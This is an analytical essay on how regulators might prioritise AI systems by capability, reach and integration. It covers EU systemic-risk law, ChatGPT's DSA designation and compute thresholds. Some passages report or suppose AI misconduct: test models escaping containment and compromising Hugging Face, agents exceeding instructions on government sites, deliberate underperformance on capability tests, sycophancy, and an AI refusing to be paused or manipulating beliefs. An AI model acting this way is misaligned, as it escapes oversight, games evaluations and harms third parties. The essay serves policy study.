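Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

Researchers have made more progress on definitions than on measurements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone, and that studies following armies over time might then detect it early. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations measured effects on individuals, so it doesn't show whether any institution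 has become less responsive to people.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems should try to increase a measure of human power. It also warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes refuse to let them pause it. Christiano's concern applies here too, because such a system may raise the measure without giving people more power.

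As a simpler first step, an inspector could have staff decide some cases every year without seeing the software's output, to check whether the office was losing its ability to judge cases itself. The inspector could also make the office work without AI for a week, to check whether it could still do the work itself.

### What the argument implies for priority

If the argument is right, user numbers are a poor guide to where the danger lies. A chatbot that a billion people ask for recipes takes over little of the work that gives people influence. Fifty products with a few thousand users each could together take over most of the work of a country's courts, tax office and police, yet none would stand out in a ranking of products. Each might also score well on substitutability, because an office could switch to another supplier within a month, even though it could no longer go back to using people.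 Regulators would have to examine the whole sector and how quickly it is delegating decisions to AI.

They would still have to consider capability. MiDAS made tens of thousands of fraud findings on its own, but Michigan still needed its residents to work, pay taxes and staff its offices. The argument requires AI that can do most of those things more cheaply than people can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path from AI capability to widespread use, then to people losing their jobs and being unable to meet their basic needs. It concludes that society would have to manage much of this risk downstream, through how it adopts AI and supports people. Tests of the most capable models would help by showing which sectors could delegate work to AI next.

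The argument also assumes there will be time for wide adoption. Christiano thinks that the faster AI improves, the less likely broad deployment becomes. If progress is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, where a regulator watching courts and tax offices would not see them.

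## Reach in the EU's definitions of systemic risk

Two EU laws require some companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the laws use different criteria to determine which companies must do so. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, depend on how many people use a service. The AI Act bases its strictest duties mainly on how capable a model is, with the number of users as a secondary consideration.

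### The Digital Services Act

The DSA applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. By the end of August 2026 the European Commission had designated 28 such services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The threshold does not depend on the technology behind a service, so a platform that sorts posts by date qualifies at the same number of users as one that sorts them with a large language model.

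The law does not define systemic risk but, as Hacker and colleagues explain, lists four categories of harm that a designated company must look for: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how the design of its recommender systems contributes to each. Some critics object that this open-ended list leaves too much to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

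The user count determines only who has to carry out the assessment. Roblox, a gaming platform, reported about 48 million monthly users in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). With 44 million, it would not have had to do the assessment, even if it exposed each child to the same risks.

### The AI Act's two routes

The AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

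AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two routes by which a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can present evidence that it lacks them.

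The second route allows the Commission to designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those set out in the first. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Either way, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

### An older model that 50,000 firms use

Suppose a company released a text model in 2023 after training it with 10²⁴ operations. Newer models now outperform it at everything, but it is cheap and reliable, and 50,000 firms in the EU have registered to use it. These firms have given accounts to 2 million employees, who use the model to answer customers, sort invoices and summarise job applications.

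The model is almost certainly general-purpose. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model qualifies if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. The model is far behind the most advanced ones, so it does not have high-impact capabilities, and only designation could bring it into the systemic-risk category. This table applies the criteria for designation, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, to the invented model.

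| Annex XIII criterion | The older model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | Small by current standards |
| Quality or size of the training data | Small by current standards |
| Computation used in training | 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text only |
| Capabilities, including autonomy and use of tools | Well below the newest models |
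| Impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | 50,000 firms, five times that number |
| Number of registered end users | 2 million, but the Act gives no figure to compare this with |

Five of the seven criteria in Annex XIII describe the model, and the other two describe its use. Unlike the Basel Committee's formula for banks, the annex gives the criteria no weights, so the Commission has to make an overall judgment.

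The wording of Article 51 supports designation. It refers to capabilities *or* an impact, and the Act presumes that a model with this many business users has a high impact. The words "or an impact" would be redundant if the Commission could designate only models with frontier capabilities, because the first route already covers all such models, whatever their compute. *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's explanatory preamble, also says that a model should count as posing a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact "due to its reach".

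This argument has a flaw, however. Under Article 51, the Commission would have to judge whether the older model's impact is equivalent to what the first route describes, but the first route describes only capabilities, so the Commission has no level of impact to use for comparison.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is a bigger obstacle. It has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. A risk from the older model could easily meet the second and third parts, but it seems to fail the first because the model has no high-impact capabilities.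 Reach appears in the definition only as one way for a risk that already meets the first part to affect the market.

The conflict would matter even after a designation. The provider would have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it could argue that its model poses none as the Act defines them. It could also ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

The European Commission's own explanations differ on whether models below the state of the art can pose systemic risks. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A it wrote before the final Code of Practice, says that some of these models may do so through their reach. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced" models. Neither document is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and it would have to read either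 "or an impact" or "specific" as meaning less than it appears to.

### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues examine how much the word "specific" excludes. On one reading, a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, counts only if it is unique to the most advanced models. That would exclude almost every risk, since older models can contribute to most of the same harms.

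Another reading is that the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an old model gives a would-be poisoner a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and a new one gives a 1 in 100 chance. That risk counts as specific because it is a hundred times higher with the new model. If both models slant their answers to one political question in fifty, that risk does not count, even if 100 million people ask such questions, because it is no higher in the new model. If developers halved the slant in new models, the risk would be even further from counting, although the old model would still slant its answers as before.

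A third reading would require only that the risk come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. The older model could then qualify through its ability to write text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer something this broad, but conclude that the second reading fits the law best. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by compute and advanced test results, which would make little sense if the term covered abilities that nearly every model has.

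They consider the result a conceptual mistake. Models far from the frontier have already caused serious harm, for example by producing fake nude images of real people. Under the definition, a model can also lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor releases a better one, even if the same people keep using it for the same purposes. And if progress stalled and dozens of models performed about equally well, it would be unclear which were the "most advanced".

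Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement of an impact on the EU market. If a chatbot spreads falsehoods about a minority, the damage may be serious without affecting prices or sales. They argue for reading "market" broadly enough to include the fundamental rights on which EU law bases it, but they would prefer to drop the requirement. The DSA doesn't require a market impact or technically advanced platforms, so they think the older law handles systemic risk better.

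They propose separating two questions that the AI Act combines: which risks are systemic, and which providers should carry the heaviest duties. Lawmakers could define systemic risk broadly and still limit the duties by compute, test results or company size, as long as they presented the limit as a practical choice. The law would then classify the older model as a systemic risk whether or not its provider had to act on it. This would be more honest, but it would not protect the 50,000 firms unless the limit also took reach into account.

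### Reasons for the link to capability

One reason to tie systemic risk to capability is that the worst outcomes depend on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues for taking reach into account but concedes that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". The danger it associates with reach is bias. For example, a popular chatbot might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. Each conversation would have little effect, but millions of them might shift public opinion. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could lead to many deaths even if it had only one user.

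But Röttger and colleagues think reach is almost certainly causing harm already, while experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. The researchers do not measure this harm, and the experiments on social media feeds suggest that effects on opinion can be small and hard to detect. Their comparison also leaves out the gradual loss of human control, because the AI Act regulates particular models and that process would involve many models at once.

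A second reason is that the EU's evaluation unit is small. Röttger and colleagues warn that a reach criterion would extend the duties to more providers, might distract from frontier risks, and would require a regulator to understand social effects as well as weapons and cybersecurity.

The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, can also cover some of what widely used models do. These duties depend on what a system is for, so they could apply to any of the 50,000 firms that use the older model to select job applicants, however modest the model is. But the EU has postponed them until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They also regulate each use separately, so nobody would necessarily examine what happens if the same fault affects thousands of firms at once.

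### Reach in the 2025 Code of Practice

Reach has a minor role in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission to explain how providers can comply with the Act. The Code separates the characteristics a risk must have to be systemic from those that only contribute. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Being "reach-dependent" is only a contributing characteristic, as are how fast the harm spreads and how hard it is to reverse. A large number of users can therefore make a systemic risk more serious, but isn't enough to make a risk systemic.

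The Code names four risks that providers must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation is closely related to the harms that Röttger and colleagues attribute to reach. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will lead them to examine discrimination or false information in practice.

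The narrow focus was deliberate. In a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes with the Code, the experts who led the work on safety say that, because of the Act's definition, they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Even so, Röttger and colleagues reviewed a late draft and found that most of the duties were general enough to work for a popular but modest model. For example, a provider could include bias tests in the same report as its tests for dangerous abilities. Measures against model theft would be less useful, since stealing a widely used chatbot would do little to increase its bias.

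### How the Commission could count a model's users

Annex XIII does not specify how to count users. The presumption of high impact requires only that a model be available to enough business users, so it could cover a model that a cloud company offers to all its customers but hardly any of them use. It could also leave out a model that only 500 firms use, even if those firms run Europe's hospitals and payment systems.

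Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports instead. Any company that offers general-purpose models to more than a set number of users, probably in the thousands, would report how many people had used each model more than a few times that month. The regulator would add up the figures from every company offering the same model and might treat reach as a factor in systemic risk once the total was in the millions. Like Bommasani's proposed declarations, the reports would cover firms that run downloaded copies for their own customers. Röttger and colleagues reject surveys and download counts as too inaccurate.

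Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with a model directly, which excludes anyone who reads an article that a model wrote or whose benefits depend on its output. They argue that including such people would put nearly every internet user within the reach of every major model. That is a fair point about a threshold, but their count would include the caseworkers in a welfare office and not the claimants. They also leave out whether a model is part of critical infrastructure. Their proposal would therefore improve how the AI Act measures reach, but not how it measures integration.

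### Whether the Commission has used these powers

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model through Annex XIII. Its August 2026 notice on the start of enforcement mentions no such designation. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document had given low priority that year to further rules on the designation criteria. Any designation should become public, because the Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of models with systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

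The compute threshold has not changed either. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the official consolidated text of 27 July still sets it at 10²⁵ operations. The Commission is supposed to adjust the figure when needed to keep up with the state of the art. Raising it would narrow the category and would not bring in an older model with many users.

The first model to test Annex XIII might have few users. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, which designs proteins and might help someone develop a biological weapon. They estimate that its training took about 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output. They still conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic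 risk, and the Commission's guidelines mostly limit the term "general-purpose" to models that work with human language.

The same condition excludes many widely used systems. A model that ranks posts in a feed does one job, so it would probably not count as general-purpose even if a billion people used it. The welfare office's scoring program certainly would not, and a simple checklist may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

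### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

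Because ChatGPT had so many users, the difficult question was whether it counted as a search engine under the DSA. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT usually writes an answer instead of listing links like a traditional search engine. A Verfassungsblog article (2026) argued that legal classification should depend on what the service does for people, who increasingly use chatbots in place of traditional search. Search Engine Journal reported that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web.

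A chatbot's treatment under the DSA can therefore depend on how its owner offers it. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission had already indicated that the DSA could cover AI models that are part of designated services. The user threshold applies regardless of the technology a service uses, but only to online platforms and search engines. A separate companion app that never searched the web might be neither, even with 100 million users in the EU.

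The process was also slow. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. That number had grown by about a third by March 2026, and the new duties apply only from January 2027, fifteen months after the disclosure. Any rule based on reach takes effect late, but much of the delay in this case came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI must assess

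By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks from its service and its algorithms. The Commission lists illegal content, harm to minors, and risks to users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for later violations.

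Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. During an election, for example, it might cite one party's website much more often than another's. They also point to media pluralism, which the DSA protects as a fundamental right. If people read ChatGPT's answer without visiting the newspaper it came from, the newspaper may lose the income that pays for its reporting.

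It is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat, in which the model answers without searching. The 159.1 million figure covers only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its private messages. But a company must also assess "related systems", which they think could include chat. They add that search and chat rely on the same model, so an assessment of search may have to examine the model's training and behaviour anyway.

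Whether the duties cover only search matters for the harms to ChatGPT users in crisis. A conversation in which someone discusses suicidal thoughts, or comes to believe that the fate of the world is in their hands, may never trigger a web search. If the duties covered only search, OpenAI might have to assess what ChatGPT says about a medicine when it looks the medicine up, but not when it answers without searching.

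The designation also lets approved outside researchers request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether the company's safeguards work, and lets other researchers collect publicly accessible data. For example, an approved researcher could ask how often ChatGPT still gives bad answers to people at risk of suicide, although OpenAI might reply that the question concerns ordinary chat.

### Where the two laws overlap and leave gaps

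Some systems come under both laws. OpenAI has duties under the AI Act for the newest models behind ChatGPT if they exceed the compute threshold, and duties under the DSA for the service itself. Under the AI Act's preamble, a company that complies with the DSA is presumed to meet the AI Act's risk duties for a model inside a designated service, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. This is meant to keep companies from having to do the same work twice. Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if someone also studies how risks from the model and risks from the service combine, as happened when Grok produced sexual images on X.

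| System | Strictest duties under the DSA | Systemic-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes for search, unsettled for ordinary chat | Yes for models with high-impact capabilities |
| A social media feed with a billion users | Yes, if the platform has 45 million users in the EU | Probably not |
| An older model that 50,000 firms use | No, unless it is part of a designated service | Disputed |
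| A welfare office's scoring program | No | No |
| A laboratory's unreleased frontier model | No | Some, if the developer plans to release it in the EU |

The last row depends on the developer's plans because the AI Act mostly applies to models on the EU market. Providers must still notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and they can learn this before training ends.

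The systems in the third and fourth rows matter mainly because institutions depend on them. The DSA counts individual users, and Annex XIII counts firms regardless of what they use a model for. Neither law has a criterion for how long those firms could manage without the model, although the EU's rules for suppliers to banks have one.

### User thresholds outside the EU

Other governments have set or proposed narrower duties at much lower user thresholds. California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, inside or outside California. Developers must offer a free tool for detecting content their systems made and include hidden markers in that content. Amendments in October 2025 moved the start date to August 2026 and added duties, from January 2027, for large platforms with more than 2 million monthly users. In December 2025, China's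 internet regulator proposed requiring providers of human-like chatbots to carry out a safety assessment once they had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The DSA's threshold is 450 times the second figure. A companion app that never searched the web would come under the Chinese proposal well before it had enough users for the EU to consider whether it was a search engine.

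## The case for putting capability first, and rules that combine both

Neither EU law requires much scrutiny of a frontier model that a laboratory uses but has not released. People who put capability first think such a model deserves the most scrutiny. They argue that one user or one system may be enough to cause the worst harms, that a regulator who waits for a model to become popular will act too late, and that laboratories use the strongest models internally before the public sees them. They can add that popular products already attract much commercial and political attention, so extra effort on them may achieve less.

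### Disasters that need only one user

A system that almost nobody uses can still have a large expected harm if a single failure could kill many people. Suppose a popular chatbot contributes to 100 deaths a year, and an unreleased model could cause an accident that kills a million people. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected deaths from the two systems are equal. At 1 in 1,000, the unreleased model's expected deaths are ten times the chatbot's, and at 1 in a million they are a hundredth of the chatbot's.

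Nobody can yet tell those probabilities apart. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares AI with industries that set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The paper says AI companies should ideally set similar limits, but it calls estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and recommends that companies rely mainly on capability tests for now.

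Someone who puts capability first can reply that uncertainty is a reason to look harder. If the chance of the accident is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 expected deaths a year, which is five times the chatbot's total. But this reasoning would give priority to any disaster someone can imagine, provided it is big enough. Capability tests partly fix this, because a model that fails at an essential step of the imagined disaster can't cause it.

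The risk of catastrophic misuse also depends on reach, even though a single user may be enough to do the damage. Suppose one person in 10 million would try to make a weapon with a model's help. A model with 1,000 users has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching such a person, while a model with a billion users probably reaches about a hundred.

Theft and loss of control, by contrast, don't require a model to have any public users. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler similarly expect the number of users to track the risk of accidents and, to some extent, misuse, but not necessarily the risk from misaligned models or from people who steal a model before its release.

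### Acting before release

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that the gravest risks could come largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. This is one of the better arguments for putting capability first, because the EU's 36 evaluators could study ten such decisions a year in depth but could not read a billion conversations.

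The way a developer releases a model affects how much harder it becomes to correct. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Even an owner with full control may struggle to remove a system that its staff can't work without.

Developers can sometimes predict a model's reach. If OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, it knows before the launch that the model could soon have a billion users. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as measurable "sometimes before deployment", though never before development, when developers can't test a model's capabilities either. A regulator could therefore ask for a forecast of users along with the test results. The timing argument is strong against a rule that counts only current users, but weaker against one that also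 counts expected users.

### Harm from models that the public could not use

Some of the strongest models have no public users. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A regulator who looked only at products on sale would have missed all three.

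OpenAI's experience that year shows that such models can affect outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, models the company was testing escaped their confined environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and the pause has since ended.

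These incidents support the claim that risk can come before public reach, because nobody could have foreseen them by counting ChatGPT's users. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, since the agents on the government websites do not appear to have exposed any private information and the harm to Hugging Face was far from a disaster.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessment to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

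### Narayanan and Kapoor on deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, think that risk arises mainly when people use AI. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Testing the model more thoroughly would not supply that information. An email provider can see that the same message went to 50,000 strangers with a suspicious link, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

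*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this reasoning to AI's effects on society. A new capability changes little until companies build it into products and other organisations reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give people time to respond. They favour putting more effort into making society resilient.

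This argument is persuasive about fraud, hiring and benefits decisions, where the harm depends on what an organisation does with the output, but less so about a model that acts by itself. OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face without anyone first having to build a product or reorganise an office. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company deploys a model when it gives the model tools and internet access, even if the company calls this testing, and that better containment is an ordinary engineering remedy. Both points are fair, but if deployment begins in the laboratory, scrutiny of deployment must begin there too.

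Their reasons for expecting slow adoption are also weakest inside an AI company. A hospital has to get approval, buy the software, train its staff and worry about lawsuits. The people who build a model can start using it for their own research the day they finish it.

### Laboratories that depend on their own models

Internal use has little reach but can involve deep integration. Suppose 1,000 employees of a laboratory use its newest model to write code, run experiments and check the work of other AI systems. If the model went offline, they could use an older one and the public would hardly notice, so by that test the model is not critical. But if it put a subtle fault into the code that trains its successor, the fault could later reach a billion people. The employees might not find it, particularly if they relied on the same model to check the code.

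Ranking systems by integration could therefore put the laboratory's model near the top, for reasons that have little to do with its test scores, while ranking them by reach would put it near the bottom. In this case integration and capability would both give the model high priority, although people often mention integration and reach together as the alternative to capability.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three figures: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two come close to measuring integration, because they describe how much a lab depends on AI and whether its staff could still intervene.

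Outsiders will find it hard to check such figures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help competitors move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

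### What compute thresholds did well

A law that puts capability first needs a way to identify capable models. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available first filter. It is available before training, and a data centre can check it without learning how the model works. It is also hard to game, because cutting compute and changing nothing else usually produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spared most universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million.

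They did not think compute measured risk well. More compute tends to mean that a model predicts text better, better prediction tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and compute had no other connection to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. So they wanted regulators to use compute to choose which models to examine, and then to use tests and risk assessments to decide what the developers must do.

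It is acceptable for a first filter to select some harmless models, because later tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because a model below the threshold may never get those tests. As developers learn to get more capability from less compute, the filter misses more dangerous models.

### How compute thresholds have weakened

When Heim and Koessler wrote, compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and the most advanced models had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Two more years of that growth would have raised the range to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷. But in December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心 adds that many had used far less. Judged by compute alone, these models would have looked no more advanced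 than the leading models of 2024.

Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's very strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶. A threshold at that level might still cover those models, but it would miss others that were at the frontier when they came out.

Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages had usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining, and Kaplan says models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage, among other things. Anthropic's figures include that later training, according to backslashN, so leaving it out can't explain why the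 figures are so low.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so the threshold would have to fall by nearly 90% to keep covering it. The lower threshold would also cover far more developers, many of them small. Heim and Koessler anticipated this dilemma, though they expected the link between compute and risk to change gradually.

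The alternative is to test capability directly, but that is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In a call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since a different prompt might bring it out, and a model may deliberately underperform. Because capability is hard to measure too, someone who puts it first can't dismiss reach merely because reach is hard to count.

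### Where the next researcher adds most

The biggest problem is not always the best one for the next researcher to work on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose scale Vendrov and Nixon used for recommender systems, considers a problem's scale, its tractability and its neglectedness. In simplified form:

value of the next researcher ≈ scale × tractability ÷ people already working on it

Scale is the harm that a complete solution would prevent. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Dividing by the number of people already working on the problem accounts for neglectedness, because a tenth person adds proportionally more to the effort than a thousandth person does.

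Suppose chatbots cause 100,000 units of harm a year and 1,000 people are working on the problem, while benefits programs cause 5,000 units and five people are working on them. In both cases, doubling the effort would solve 20% of the problem. The next researcher on chatbots would prevent 100,000 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000 = 20 units of harm, while the next one on benefits programs would prevent 5,000 × 0.2 ÷ 5 = 200, or ten times as much. This advantage would disappear once 50 people were working on benefits programs, since the next researcher would then prevent 20 units in either place. If doubling the effort on benefits programs would solve only 1% of the problem, chatbots would be the better choice from the start.

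Popular products already get a lot of attention, but some of their faults can still be neglected. Regulators have designated ChatGPT, and more than 170 clinicians worked on its responses to people in crisis. Commercial attention, however, goes mostly to faults that lose a company money or customers. Users liked ChatGPT's sycophantic answers, so market pressure alone might never have removed them.

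Unreleased models also get attention. Their developers have paused training over them, and politicians argue about them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses rules that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for frontier developers, including risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The welfare office's program is probably the most neglected, because it is neither impressive nor famous and the people it harms have little money for lawyers.

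Tractability also depends on who the researcher is. An evaluator who can work inside an AI laboratory may do more good there than anywhere else. One without such access can't examine an unreleased model, but can read X's published ranking code or use a browser extension to reorder people's feeds, as several teams have done without the platforms' help. A specialist in biological weapons could do little to help a welfare office. A single ranking of AI systems is therefore more useful to a funder, who can move money between problems, than to a researcher, who can't easily change specialties.

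### Four systems under five rules

Four hypothetical systems show how the choice of rule affects a regulator's list. A laboratory's unreleased frontier model has 1,000 users, all employees. A chatbot has a billion users and a social feed has 3 billion. A benefits program scores 100,000 claimants.

In this table, the capability and integration scores are rough judgments out of 10. The reach score counts powers of ten, so reaching 1,000 people scores 3 and reaching a billion scores 9.

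| System | Capability | Reach | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased frontier model | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Mass-market chatbot | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Social feed | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Benefits-scoring program | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The table lists the systems in order of capability. Ranked by reach, they are the feed, the chatbot, the benefits program and then the frontier model. Suppose the regulator examines every system that scores at least 7 under the chosen rule.

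| Rule | Systems it selects | Systems it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | Frontier model, chatbot | Feed, benefits program |
| Reach alone | Chatbot, feed | Frontier model, benefits program |
| Either capability or reach | Frontier model, chatbot, feed | Benefits program |
| Both capability and reach | Chatbot | Frontier model, feed, benefits program |
| Average of all three scores | Chatbot (7.3) | Frontier model (6.7), feed (5.2), benefits program (5.0) |

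Only the chatbot is on every list. Requiring both capability and reach makes sense for catastrophic misuse, which becomes more likely when a model with a dangerous ability has more users. But it is a poor general rule, because it would exclude a model that escapes during testing and a feed that changes people's politics.

The average includes integration but still ranks the benefits program last. An average lets a low score offset a high one, but the program's simplicity does not protect a claimant who loses her income. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. If integration counted for 60% of the score and the other two for 20% each, the frontier model would score 6.8, the benefits program 6.6, the chatbot 6.4 and the feed 3.9. The benefits program would rise from last place to second, and the chatbot would fall from first to third.

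A rule that selected any system scoring at least 7 on capability, reach or integration would include all four, but it could require a lot of work. Suppose 100 systems meet the threshold for capability, 100 meet the threshold for reach, and 20 of these meet both. Requiring both would leave 20 systems to examine, and accepting either would leave 180. Adding integration might bring in thousands of small programs in welfare offices, hospitals and courts. The first step would have to be quick, such as a short declaration of what a system does and how long its owner could manage without it.

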